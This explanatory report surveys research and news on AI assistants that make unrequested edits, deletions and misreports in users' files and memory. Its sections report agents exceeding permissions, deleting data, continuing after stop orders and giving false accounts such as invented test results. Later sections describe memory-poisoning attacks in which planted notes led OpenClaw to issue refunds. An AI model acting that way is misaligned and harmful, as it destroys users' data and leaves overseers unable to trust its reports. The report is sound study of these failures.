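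*The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) uses OfficeEditBench, a set of 170 tasks on spreadsheets, presentations and text documents, to test whether models leave the rest of a document alone. In one task, a workbook gives California's electricity total for January 2024 as 20,705,477 megawatt-hours, while the approved records give 20,075,477. The assistant must correct the workbook, a chart in the meeting slides and the conclusions that depend on the figure. It must not change the raw records or the figures for other states and months.

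Wu and Wu ran the tasks on three products: WorkBuddy, Doubao and Codex, whose records name the model as gpt-6-sol. That produced 510 outcomes, frozen on 26 September 2026. They scored the required updates separately from the protected content, which can include formulas, notes and layout as well as text. An output passed the strict standard only if it passed every check for its task. These were the strict pass rates:

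| Tier | WorkBuddy | Doubao | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: one file, one local edit | 43 of 50 (86%) | 29 of 50 (58%) | 42 of 50 (84%) |
| Medium: business edits, sometimes across linked files | 37 of 70 (53%) | 35 of 70 (50%) | 44 of 70 (63%) |
| Hard: a spreadsheet, a presentation and a document together | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

Codex made every requested change in the easy tier. All eight of its failures were in spreadsheets where a hidden worksheet called "Lists" became visible after the edit. The other structural features that Wu and Wu checked had not changed. This repetition suggests a fault in how Codex or its software saved spreadsheets, rather than eight separate decisions by the model, though the cause wasn't traced.

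For most spreadsheets this would be a nuisance at worst, but it could matter more in a household budget whose owner had hidden a sheet of salaries before sharing the file. Such a change is also easy to miss in an average score. Each of the eight outputs scored 90 out of 100, but Codex's average for the easy tier was 98.4.

Some failures in the medium tier affected the meaning of a document. WorkBuddy correctly changed a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance, but the new text no longer required a compliant invoice first. This resembles the loss of the penicillin line, except that the missing condition was in the passage the assistant had to edit. A user checking for the new deadline would find it and might look no further. In another task, the spreadsheet showed the right average, but the average no longer updated when the source figures changed. The person running WorkBuddy reported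 that it had replaced the formula with a fixed number.

The cases closest to a silent edit are those where an assistant made all the required updates but still failed the strict test. Among medium-tier outputs with perfect scores for the required updates, 8 of WorkBuddy's 45 and 5 of Codex's 49 failed it. Comparable figures for Doubao are missing.

### What the zero scores can support

Assistants that scored 0 out of 50 may still have produced useful files, because one failed check anywhere in a task's three files was enough to fail the task. The hard tasks used spreadsheets with 160,000 rows or more, presentations with over 100 slides and documents of about 90 pages. On average, the assistants got between 43.5 and 51.3 points out of 100.

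Under this kind of scoring, each additional check is another chance for good work to be wrongly rejected. WorkBuddy's records contain 4 checks per easy task and about 40 per hard task. Suppose each check wrongly rejected good work 2% of the time, independently of the others. Flawless work would then pass an easy task with probability 0.98⁴, or 92%, but a hard one with probability 0.98⁴⁰, or 45%. So part of the drop between tiers could come from the scoring.

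Wu and Wu found some wrong or doubtful rejections when they inspected individual files. Codex entered the exact approved electricity figure in one chart, but the checker rejected it because the reference answer was rounded. In another task, Codex's notes clearly excluded four cancelled flights but lacked the Chinese phrase that the checker required. No independent human reviewers have judged the outputs, so the share of such rejections is unknown.

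Mistaken checks are unlikely to explain all the zeros. Under the 2% assumption, flawless work would have passed dozens of the 150 hard tasks. The checks also accepted all 50 reference answers, although this is weaker evidence than it sounds because both may share the same assumptions. No hard output from any of the three products passed all the checks on required updates, so strictness about protected content alone doesn't explain the zeros. It seems safe to conclude that the assistants left real work undone or did it wrongly. Finding out how many of their files an ordinary user would have accepted would require human judges.

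Human judgement changed the picture only modestly in the bug-fixing tests by Zhu and colleagues. They inserted the bugs themselves into 400 short programs, so they knew the smallest possible fix. They then measured excess editing as

excess = size of the model's edit − size of the smallest fix

with both sizes expressed as a share of the program's text. A blinded audit of 100 working repairs with high excess found unnecessary edits in 82.3% of the cases that the auditors could decide. The others were legitimate fixes of a different kind. Office documents offer more ways of being right than a ten-line program does, so the error rate there could be higher.

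The results also can't support a ranking of the three products. Some WorkBuddy scores came from second or third attempts, Doubao's hard-tier scores came after reruns and corrections, and the records don't show how Codex's outputs were selected in two of the tiers. The 50 hard tasks share only four sets of source material, so they are much less varied than 50 tasks with separate sources would be.

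### Unrequested actions in email and calendars

DELEGATE-52 and OfficeEditBench both examine finished files. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), the researchers instead examined each action that an assistant took. They gave 11 models 201 tasks in a simulated workspace with email, a calendar and support tickets. Each task came with a list of permitted changes, and the test for an unrequested change was a subtraction:

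unauthorised changes = changes made − changes permitted

If a user asks to cancel one meeting in a weekly series, the set of permitted changes contains only that cancellation. If the assistant then cancels the whole series as well, that second change is unauthorised. An ordinary program compares the assistant's changes with the permitted set, so the result doesn't depend on another model's rating.

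Of the 2,211 runs, 15.2% included an unauthorised change, and about half of those changes were visible to people outside the workspace. Much of the total came from ambiguous requests, such as one to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when Alice had sent two emails with that subject. The models had instructions to ask in such cases, so any change counted as a violation. They made a change in 38.8% of these cases.

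The rate was much lower for clear requests. Models made an unauthorised change in 4.1% of the runs in which they completed an unambiguous task. Across all tasks, the rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, with GPT-5.4 at 7.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 13.4%. Models that completed more tasks did not tend to make fewer unauthorised changes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 achieved the user's goal almost equally often, but DeepSeek's rate of unauthorised changes was more than three times as high.

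These figures count breaches of permission, not the harm they caused, so an unnecessary comment on a ticket counts the same as an email to the wrong person. The comparison records which item and which fields changed, but not whether the new contents were right. The altered metformin dose would therefore count as authorised, because the woman had asked the assistant to edit that file. A comparison of contents like the one in DELEGATE-52 would detect the change.

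### Private files and users who review the result

None of these tests used anybody's private records. Laban and colleagues needed documents they could legally publish, and found most of them on GitHub, a site where programmers share files. Wu and Wu used company filings, retail data and city contracts, and added invented people and approvals. Personal notes may be harder to edit safely, because they contain abbreviations that only the owner understands and facts recorded nowhere else. But they are also usually much shorter than a 90-page report, which should make them easier. The published results don't show which effect is larger.

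The tests also left out review by the user. In DELEGATE-52, each edit followed automatically from the last, so an error in the third round trip stayed in the document for the other seven. A user who noticed it could have restored an earlier copy and prevented much of the accumulated damage, particularly since most of it came from a few large errors. Review would help less with a single changed figure.

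The scores also didn't depend on whether an assistant had told its user about the extra changes, so these benchmarks can't separate silent edits from disclosed ones. Codex would still have scored 90 if its closing message had mentioned that the "Lists" sheet was now visible.

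## Reported cases of lost and altered files

People who complain about an assistant often describe how they discovered the damage and whether the assistant mentioned it, details that the benchmarks leave out. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Their survey also introduced YoloFS, a file system that holds back an assistant's changes until the user accepts them.

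### How the survey collected and labelled reports

Most of the reports (205) came from GitHub issue trackers, where users tell developers about faults. Another 31 came from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of security flaws. Zhong and colleagues excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

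The reports involve 13 harnesses, led by Claude Code with 97, Codex with 61 and Cursor with 37. These counts depend on how many people use each harness and where they complain, so they can't be used to rank the harnesses by safety. The search also seems to have favoured recent complaints. About 30 of the Claude Code reports have issue numbers between 34,000 and 35,200, a range that covers roughly 3% of the tracker's issue numbers up to that point.

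Zhong and colleagues classed 158 reports as *incidents*, in which harm had occurred, and 49 as *exploits*, in which someone had demonstrated a way to cause harm. The other 83 were *weaknesses*, flaws with no demonstrated harm, such as a permission setting that the harness ignored.

The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to develop their categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100 and reviewed its output. They do not report how often the labels agreed, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. Most reports rely on the complaining user's account of events.

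### Damage, discovery and recovery

The survey's figures on harm cover the 207 incidents and exploits, and each percentage excludes reports where the answer was unknown. Writing to files accounted for 44%, deletion for 39%, and leaks of secrets such as passwords for 17%. In 42% of reports, the harm reached beyond the project folder to system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) or secrets (13%).

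Small alterations may not be well represented, even though writes make up a large share of the cases. A write can destroy as much as a deletion, and the survey's main examples are files emptied or overwritten with placeholder text. In one report, Codex replaced 30,000 lines of code with the single addition its user had requested.

A few reported cases are more like that of the health file. Claude Code rewrote a whole backup file instead of making a targeted edit, and silently dropped the table of contents. Codex overwrote a research document with summaries, although its user had asked it only to read the folder. Google's Gemini CLI repeatedly truncated a long project log, which deleted old entries. Another user was running five agents and couldn't tell which one was deleting files in the background.

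In 40% of reports with a known outcome, users could not fully reverse the loss, with everything affected lost in 23% and part of it in 17%. Recovery was easy in 31% and took substantial effort in 29%. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, describes one of the total losses, more than 370 GB of deleted files. The owner's recovery software estimated that it would need to run continuously for about 18 days.

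Affected users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of reports, later in 10%, and never in 8% (figures are rounded). Discovery can be slow even when a whole folder disappears. In an uncorroborated report, *Cursor/Claude Code deleted my entire Documents folder on macOS*, a user wrote that he found the folder empty only when he went back to it.

A survey of complaints misses people who never notice the damage, such as a woman who still believes her health file is intact, so the 83% figure is not a detection rate. Security researchers reported the cases in which the user stayed unaware, and these typically involved the theft of passwords or access keys.

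The assistant carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the reports that described its reaction. It recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%, for example by inventing test results. Zhong and colleagues call these false accounts lies, although one can rarely tell from a complaint whether they were deliberate. Most of these users must therefore have found the harm without the assistant telling them.

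### Causes in the model, the harness and the user's approvals

Zhong and colleagues looked for causes in all 290 reports. They identified the model as a cause in 168, the harness in 218 and the user's review in 105. Many reports have more than one cause, so the counts overlap.

| Source | Cause | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Wrong action: pursuing a different goal (76), going beyond the task (50) or misusing a tool (27) | 130 |
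| Model | Instructions ignored (38) or lost when the harness compressed a long conversation (28) | 56 |
| Model | Prompt injection | 21 |
| Harness | Failed safeguards: shell commands that get around the rules for built-in tools (77), filters that check a command's wording (52) and badly fitting sandboxes (41) | 147 |
| Harness | Fixed permissions that are too loose or too strict for the task | 130 |
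| User | Automatic approval of every action | 80 |
| User | Approval prompts that don't show what a command will do | 31 |

A sandbox restricts which files a command can reach. It works poorly when it blocks legitimate work, which pushes people to switch it off, or when it leaves valuable files where commands can still reach them.

Prompt injection contributed to only 7% of the reports, so most describe mishaps with no attacker involved. The harness total is harder to interpret because it includes many of the 83 weaknesses. A sandbox that fails to start counts as a harness failure even if nobody lost a file.

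Without automatic approval, a user can face hundreds of prompts in one session, as Zhong and colleagues point out, so turning it on doesn't amount to carelessness. One Cursor user switched off deletion protection so that the assistant could clear duplicate files, and it later deleted 90% of the project. That loss required a mistaken action by the model, a harness whose only options were too strict or too loose, and a user who had chosen the loose one.

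### Four losses that reached the news

In February 2026, the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. According to The Indian Express' *I nearly had a heart attack*, the assistant asked for permission to delete temporary Office files, and he agreed. It then deleted a folder containing 15 years of family photographs, which his approval did not cover. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes a screenshot in which the assistant explained that its script had run a delete command on what it took to be a separate, empty folder.

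The assistant reported the mistake almost at once. The photographs weren't in the trash, iCloud had already synced the new folder structure, and Davidov's wife had no Time Machine backup. Apple then directed him to an iCloud feature that keeps removed files for 30 days, and he began restoring tens of thousands of them. Mint's *Claude AI nearly erases 15 years of photos* quotes Davidov, who was relieved that the assistant had admitted the mistake promptly: "It would have been brutal to not know and let the recovery option expire." The whole account comes from Davidov's posts, including the screenshot.

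In the same month, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, lost control of OpenClaw. After testing it for weeks on a small practice inbox, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her real one and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. She then saw a message on her phone, included in The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire*, in which OpenClaw said it planned to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. It kept running despite her orders to stop, so she ran to the computer and shut down its processes by hand.

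The agent reported trashing or archiving hundreds of emails. Many may have been recoverable, since neither action necessarily erases a message, but the news reports don't give the number Yue recovered. She says the large inbox forced the harness to compress the conversation, and that this lost her instruction. Tom's Hardware accepts her account in *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, and the explanation matches the 28 reports of lost instructions in the survey.

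When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it replied that it did and that it had violated it. This is consistent with her explanation, because her question had just repeated the instruction. But her explanation is still an inference, and the public evidence for the case is her posts and screenshots.

In September 2026, a developer told Claude Code to repair software for analysing stock-options data by working on copies and leaving the originals alone. TechRadar's *I broke something* describes how the cleanup of an old test copy also deleted the developer's live files. The copy contained 614 *junctions*, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another location, in this case the live files. The cleanup followed them and removed about 55,550 files in under two minutes. About 7,300 of those were meant to be deleted, and the other 48,218 were live files.

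The assistant told the user immediately that it had broken something. It had also destroyed the local Git history and Git's stored copies of the files, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore their contents. Anyone who checked only the list would have thought the backup was intact. This case has the weakest support of the four because it rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. The mechanism is credible, however, because Zhong and colleagues list an earlier report in which Claude Code followed junctions and deleted a user's Windows profile folders.

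William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude in November 2026 to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes, and went to lunch. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* reports that he returned to a message from Claude saying it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a set of class notes from 2023. The page check had found one wrong citation, off by one page. Baude restored everything through Dropbox's version history. The NDTV article and Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* both rely on what he posted.

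He would probably have noticed within days that the syllabus was gone, since he was teaching from it. He might not have noticed that the 2023 notes were missing until he next needed them, and by then Dropbox might not have kept the old versions.

All four stories include an admission by the assistant, compared with 21% of the survey's reports. If each story had a 21% chance of including one, all four would do so about once in 500 times. Assistants may admit damage more often now than they did at the time of the survey. Editors may also prefer stories with a screenshot of the assistant apologizing, and owners may not know an assistant was responsible unless it admits it. Either way, these well-known cases are a poor guide to how assistants behave after damaging a file.

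### Faults that companies confirmed

Some accounts are supported by more than a user's word. In July 2026, Willison (2026) reproduced a statement by Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI's Codex team, which had investigated "a handful of reports" of GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleting files. Most commonly, the user had given Codex full access without a sandbox. The model then tried to redefine `$HOME`, which normally points to the user's home folder, to point to a temporary folder, but mistakenly deleted the real home folder instead.

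In *Agent Read tool silently zeroes out files in external repositories*, a 2026 thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user reported that files had become empty although the assistant had made no tool call to change them. Cursor replied that this was a known kind of bug, in which the program's internal copy of a file stops matching the version on disk and the file is left empty. The user could restore the files from Git.

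The model's tool calls did not request these changes, so there was no reason for its output to mention them. A record of those calls would have shown only file reads, so an investigator who trusted it would have looked elsewhere for the cause.

### Why small alterations rarely become reports

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the route into a public incident database as a funnel. Someone must detect the harm and recognise that AI caused it. A record must survive and reach a person who reports it. The people who run the database must then pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. Biases at these stages compound, so a type of harm that is somewhat less likely to pass each one can be almost absent from the database.

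Davidov's photographs passed every stage within hours. The missing penicillin line would probably go undetected. Even if the woman noticed it, she might blame her own memory, have no earlier copy to show anyone, or not bother to report one missing line.

Some invented numbers show how far this can distort the picture. Suppose assistants cause 1,000 large deletions and 10,000 small alterations:

| | Large deletions | Small alterations |
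|---|---|---|
| Number that occur | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Owner notices | 90% | 5% |
| Owner who notices blames the assistant | 80% | 20% |
| Owner who blames it reports it publicly | 5% | 1% |
| Public reports | 36 | 1 |

In this example, alterations are ten times as common as deletions, but deletions produce 36 times as many reports. The actual percentages are unknown, so nobody can calculate the number of alterations from the reports.

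Overwriting a file falls somewhere between losing it and altering it. In *Codex overwrote months of my local project work*, a user on OpenAI's forum wrote that Codex had replaced his newest work with an outdated copy of the same project. He said he had chosen a setting that was supposed to make Codex ask him about potentially unsafe actions. This account, too, rests only on the user's word. An old version of a project can look complete and still work, so someone less familiar with the latest changes could have kept using it.

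Other collections of incidents have the same limitation. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) warns that its counts reflect who publishes, and that its largest block of records came from one research site. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that harms that build up slowly rarely produce a reportable event. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which drew on posts on X, says its cases probably favour dramatic behaviour seen by technically literate users.

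Statisticians can at least calculate how little a biased collection reveals. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends a method due to Charles Manski, which makes no assumption about the unreported cases. If a share *ρ* of all cases goes unreported, and a share *p* of the reported ones has some feature, then

(1 − *ρ*)*p* ≤ true share ≤ (1 − *ρ*)*p* + *ρ*

In the survey, 83% of users noticed the problem at once. If nine in ten cases go unreported, the true share could be anywhere from 8.3% to 98.3%. Collecting more complaints of the same kind would narrow this range only if it also reduced the unreported share.

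### How sampling could measure the rate

A rate needs a denominator, which means counting the sessions in which nothing went wrong as well as those in which something did. Researchers would have to draw sessions at random from all those in which an assistant could change a user's files, whether or not anyone complained. For each one they would need a copy of the files from before and after. They would compare the copies, ask the owner which changes they had requested, and check which of the others the assistant had disclosed. Then

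rate of silent edits = sessions with at least one silent edit ÷ sessions sampled

A sample of a few thousand sessions could be enough. If 10 sessions in 1,000 contained a silent edit, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If 3,000 sessions contained none, researchers could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 1 in 1,000. Measuring rarer but more dangerous changes, such as a lost allergy entry, would require a larger sample.

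Companies are in the best position to do this. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers and deployers can collect full data on their own systems, while public databases depend on what people publish or volunteer. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* also recommends recording near misses (failures caught before they take effect), as aviation's confidential reporting system does.

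Company logs alone would not be enough, though. The Cursor fault would not have appeared as a write in a log of tool calls, and a log can't show whether the woman wanted her dose changed. Researchers would also need the files and their owners' cooperation, and people willing to share their health notes and mail may differ from other users. Volunteers who knew the purpose of the study might also check their files more carefully than usual. If the researchers compared the files themselves, this would not affect the count of silent edits, but it would make users seem better at noticing them than they usually are.

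## Notes that assistants keep about their users

Complaints about lost files cannot show how often files are lost, but researchers have counted changes to one kind of personal record, the notes an assistant keeps about its user, including changes no one complained about. The assistant writes these notes itself and the user may never have read them, so she has even less to check a change against than she does with her health file.

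### How an assistant writes and reuses an entry

*Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of planted memories, reduces the process to two formulas. If *M* is the set of stored notes and *U* is what the user has just sent, then

*M*′ = *M* ∪ *W*(*U*, *M*)

where *W* is whatever writes the notes. It can be the model itself, making a tool call as in ChatGPT, or a separate program that monitors the conversation. In a later session the user sends *U*′, and the answer is

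*y* = *G*(*U*′, *R*(*U*′, *M*′))

where *R* picks out the relevant notes and *G* is the language model. Suppose the woman mentions metformin while asking for a recipe. *W* adds "User takes metformin", and a month later *R* retrieves that line when she asks about side effects. In this scheme the model receives the line but not the conversation it came from.

The first formula only adds notes, whereas real products also rewrite them. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's saved memories in 2024 relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something. In April 2025 the company added a background process, called dreaming, that draws notes from past chats without a request. A version released in June 2026 also revises notes as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". But the end of July is weak evidence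 that the trip took place. If the user cancelled it and never told ChatGPT, the update would replace a true note about the user's plans with a false claim that they went.

OpenClaw and similar assistants keep their notes in text files on the owner's computer. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) explain that these assistants condense their memory when it outgrows what the model can read at once. They warn that condensing can make permanent an error or text that an attacker planted.

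### What the user can see and correct

OpenAI says that ChatGPT tells users when it adds or updates a saved memory. When Zaman and Hoque (2026) tested this in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, the notice did not always appear.

ChatGPT users can also read and correct a "memory summary". Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* describes a second control, which lists the information behind a personalised answer and lets the user edit or delete it. The summary has largely replaced an itemised list, although Zaman and Hoque note that in September 2026 users could still switch back to the list. AI Toolbox, a third-party guide, reports OpenAI's caveat that the summary may not include everything ChatGPT can draw on. Silent edits are also hard to spot in a summary, because its wording may change harmlessly whenever ChatGPT regenerates it.

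OpenAI tells users who want to remove a fact to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it, and then to check the summary, other chats, stored files and connected apps.

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested how well such controls work on five assistants, all with memory on by default. In June and July 2026 they used free accounts to pose as two invented people, and mentioned about 83 personal details for each in ordinary conversation. They then deleted the chats but kept the stored notes, and compared the visible notes with the assistants' answers to direct questions. Finally, they deleted everything, waited 48 hours and asked again.

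| Assistant | Details visible in its notes | Details it gave when asked directly | Answers that still revealed the detail after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 71.1% | 26.7% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 25.3% | 0.6% |
| Copilot | none | 34.9% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | none | 30.1% | 0.0% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 48.2% | 13.4% |

On average, direct questions revealed 21 percentage points more of the details than the visible notes did. Open questions such as "What do you remember about me?" revealed less than direct ones. When asked this way, ChatGPT gave only 31.3% of the details, fewer than its visible notes did.

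The deletion figures are less stable. Copilot's rate was only 1.9% in a second set of tests. OpenAI allows up to 30 days for some deletions, so part of what remained might have disappeared later. Still, if a wrong dose were among the hidden details, the woman could not find it by reading her notes.

### Entries that nobody asked for

European users can obtain a copy of the data a company holds about them, and researchers have asked people to donate those copies. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed ChatGPT histories from 80 regular users, mostly in the United States and Europe. The histories recorded each time ChatGPT used the tool it then had for storing, changing or deleting notes. Sixty-five of the users had entries, 2,050 in total.

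To find out who prompted each entry, Dash and colleagues searched the user's preceding message for trigger words such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget". They detected a request for 84 entries, or 4%.

This method can miss a request that contains no trigger word, such as "from now on, call me Sam", or one that the user made a few messages earlier. The trigger words are all English, although 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. The method can also count messages that are not requests, such as one about a grocery store. Only very large errors would change the conclusion. Even if the search missed four requests for every one it found, about 80% of the entries would still have been made without a request.

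A September 2026 study by Zaman and Hoque closes some of these gaps. They examined 7,051 memory updates from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Their trigger phrases covered English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and they also accepted misspelled phrases at least 80% similar to one on the list. They classed 95.36% of the updates as automatic, almost the same share as in the first study. But both studies would have missed a request worded in a way that neither list included.

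The donated histories don't show which updates came with a notice, so these percentages are not rates of silent edits. Users also didn't necessarily object to updates they hadn't requested, since some people leave memory on because they like it. The figures conflict with OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, which describes saved memories as details that users "have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". Another OpenAI page, which Dash and colleagues quote, says that ChatGPT may also save useful details without being asked.

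Both studies describe the older system of saved memories. They may be difficult to repeat on the new system because, according to Zaman and Hoque, ChatGPT's data export no longer seems to contain the memory entries.

### Whether the entries matched what users had said

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the entries were grounded in what users had said. This figure is the average share of an entry's words that also occur in the user's history, which is a weak test of truth. If a user wrote "My sister is allergic to penicillin, but I'm not", the false entry "User is allergic to penicillin" would score 80%, because four of its five words occur in the message.

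The history in this comparison also included earlier entries, so an entry that repeated an earlier false one could look well grounded. The overlap with the latest message alone was 47%.

A second test comes closer to the question. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each entry followed from the user's history:

- The user had said it directly, or the entry paraphrased the user: 77%.
- The entry was a logical inference: 14%.
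- The history gave it weak support: 5%.
- The history gave it no support, or contradicted it: 4%.

The last two groups total roughly 185 entries, but not all of these were false. The researchers read a sample and found two main causes of low ratings. In some cases the user had uploaded a file that GPT-4o could not see. One user asked for a cover letter and attached a document, and ChatGPT saved the user's name, presumably from the document. In other cases ChatGPT had inferred too much from a request. After "Give me bands like Nirvana", it recorded "User likes Nirvana", which is plausible but not what the user said.

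Dash and colleagues don't say how many entries each cause explains, so the share of false entries is unknown. It could be below 9%, because entries from uploaded files may be accurate. It could be higher, because an entry can follow from the conversation and still be wrong about the person, for instance when the user was joking or asking for someone else.

An entry can also mislead by leaving out when something was true. Zaman and Hoque describe temporary complaints recorded as lasting traits, such as "User experiences a persistent dry cough". They give examples but don't count how often this happens.

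Many of the entries concerned matters where a mistake could do harm. GPT-4o labelled 28% of the entries in the first study as containing personal data, as EU law defines it, and 7% as containing specially protected data such as health information. These labels are rough, since they matched the human annotators' only 74% of the time on average. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to store sensitive details unless asked. But 7% of the 2,050 entries is about 143, and only 84 requests were detected across all entries, so dozens of the specially protected entries must have been stored without a detected request.

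### Why a false entry keeps doing harm

Suppose the woman once asked ChatGPT about her brother's metformin, and it recorded "User takes 850 mg of metformin". Months later she asks it to put her health file in order. The file lists 500 mg, but the note has 850 mg, so the assistant may change the file to 850 mg. If she then asks whether the dose is right, the assistant finds the same dose in both records, although the file's figure was copied from the note. Restoring the file from a backup would not remove the note, so the assistant could make the same change the next time she asked for an edit.

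A wrong line in an assistant's memory can affect any later task for which the harness retrieves it, including tasks where the user has no reason to think of that line. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (Leshin, Shah and Timmis, 2026) cites a demonstration by Cisco in which text planted in Claude Code's memory file altered the assistant's behaviour across sessions and projects because it treated the file as authoritative.

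False notes can also make a dangerous action look ordinary. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, planted a note in OpenClaw's memory saying that its owner routinely issued refunds. OpenClaw normally asked for confirmation before refunding a batch of payments. With the note, it took a vague request for "the usual" refunds as permission and issued them. A false note about whom the owner trusts is even harder to catch, because there is no bank statement or log to check it against.

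### How often planted notes worked

Wang and colleagues ran OpenClaw on a real computer connected to Gmail, the payment service Stripe (in test mode) and local files. They tested 12 kinds of harm, including permanently deleting the owner's recent emails and sending medical records to a stranger. Without planted material, the assistant carried out the harmful action in 10% to 36.7% of attempts, depending on the model. With false facts in its memory or in the current conversation, the rate was 44.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant model, and 89.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers planted the false facts themselves, so these figures don't show how often an outsider would manage to do so.

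A fuller memory offers some protection against planted notes. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), they worked less often once the memory held about 50 sessions of ordinary history, because they had to compete with genuine notes for retrieval. The attacks also made the assistant worse at recalling the genuine history in three of the five memory systems, and an owner could easily miss this.

Text from an outsider may lead an assistant to store more personal details even when the outsider intends no harm. Jarin and colleagues pasted in emails and documents that happened to contain phrases such as "remember this", then asked for help with the text. Copilot stored 65.1% of personal details, compared with 39.8% in ordinary conversation, and Claude stored 47.0%, compared with 31.3%.

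### The cost of blocking changes

The obvious defence is to stop the assistant from changing its notes without permission. Wang and colleagues tested this by instructing the models to be cautious about editing their memory and profile files, and to wait for the owner's approval. They then sent two matched sets of requests, one malicious and one legitimate, such as noting a contact's details. The table gives the share of requests that led to a change:

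| Model | Malicious, unprotected | Malicious, protected | Legitimate, unprotected | Legitimate, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.6% | 16.8% | 100% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 10.0% |

The instruction cut malicious changes from 87% to 5% on average, and by up to 97 percentage points. But it also cut legitimate updates from 100% to about 6%. The models had mostly stopped making either kind of change, without learning to tell them apart. Sonnet 4.5 let through a slightly larger share of the malicious changes than of the legitimate ones.

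Wang and colleagues call this a trade-off between safety and an assistant's ability to learn, which somewhat overstates the loss. They checked whether the files had changed, so an update waiting for approval would count as blocked, even though the owner could approve it in daily use. The main drawback would be many more approval requests, and for each one the owner would have to judge a plausible sentence about herself. The woman could reject a wrong dose that way if she read the request. The protection was also only an instruction to the model and did not technically prevent changes to the files, which is why some malicious changes still got through.

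One advantage of checking actions instead of notes was that the assistant could still update its notes. When Sonnet 4.5 had to go through a safety checklist before acting, the success rate of attacks using false facts fell from 89.2% to 17.5%. However, the researchers counted any pause for confirmation as a successful defence, so a checklist that interrupted every task would have scored perfectly. The checklist was also much less effective against attacks that hid harmful code in add-on programs, which still succeeded 63.8% of the time.

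A false note can read exactly like a true one, so another approach is to judge a note by its origin, as in Biba's rules. Pirch and colleagues recommend tracking where each piece of memory came from, but the four assistants they examined mix trusted and untrusted text in the model's input. A label of origin would not stop an attacker who had taken over the owner's account, since the attacker's notes would appear to come from the owner. But it could show the woman that "850 mg" came from a question about her brother.

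## Whether an assistant's account of its own actions can be relied on

The quickest way to find out what an assistant has changed is to ask it. Suppose the woman asks whether anything in her health file changed besides the order of the lines. Unless the model opens the file again, it will answer from its context (the conversation so far), as it did in its closing message.

The way the assistant made the edit determines what its context contains. If it rewrote the whole file, the context holds the 40 lines it read and the 39 it wrote. Carefully comparing them would reveal both mistakes, but the model might not make that comparison. If it ran a script, the context may hold only the script and a message that it finished without errors. The model could then describe what the script was supposed to do, but not what it did to the file.

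In a long session, the harness may also have compressed the conversation. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) explains that OpenClaw prompts the model to save important information to its notes just before compression. A model that hadn't detected the altered dose would have no reason to save it, so a report written after compression could easily leave it out.

### Three ways for a report to be wrong

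An assistant's account of its own actions may be wrong in three ways. Suppose an assistant edits a woman's file and tells her, "No other lines changed," when the metformin line had also changed. If it ran a script and saw only a success message, it lacked the information to make that claim. If it rewrote the file itself and never compared the two versions, it had the information but misdescribed the result. If the harness returned a list of changed lines that included the metformin line, the claim plainly contradicted the assistant's own context.

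Comparing the assistant's report with the file before and after the edit shows whether the report was false. The exact text in the model's context when it wrote the report shows whether it had the information it needed to report the edit correctly. The user usually has only the report and the new file.

Even a plain contradiction doesn't prove deception, because a model can overlook a line in a long context. The reasoning that some models write out before they answer may not settle the matter either. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) found that the reasoning of Qwen3-Max-Thinking often contained arguments that an action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

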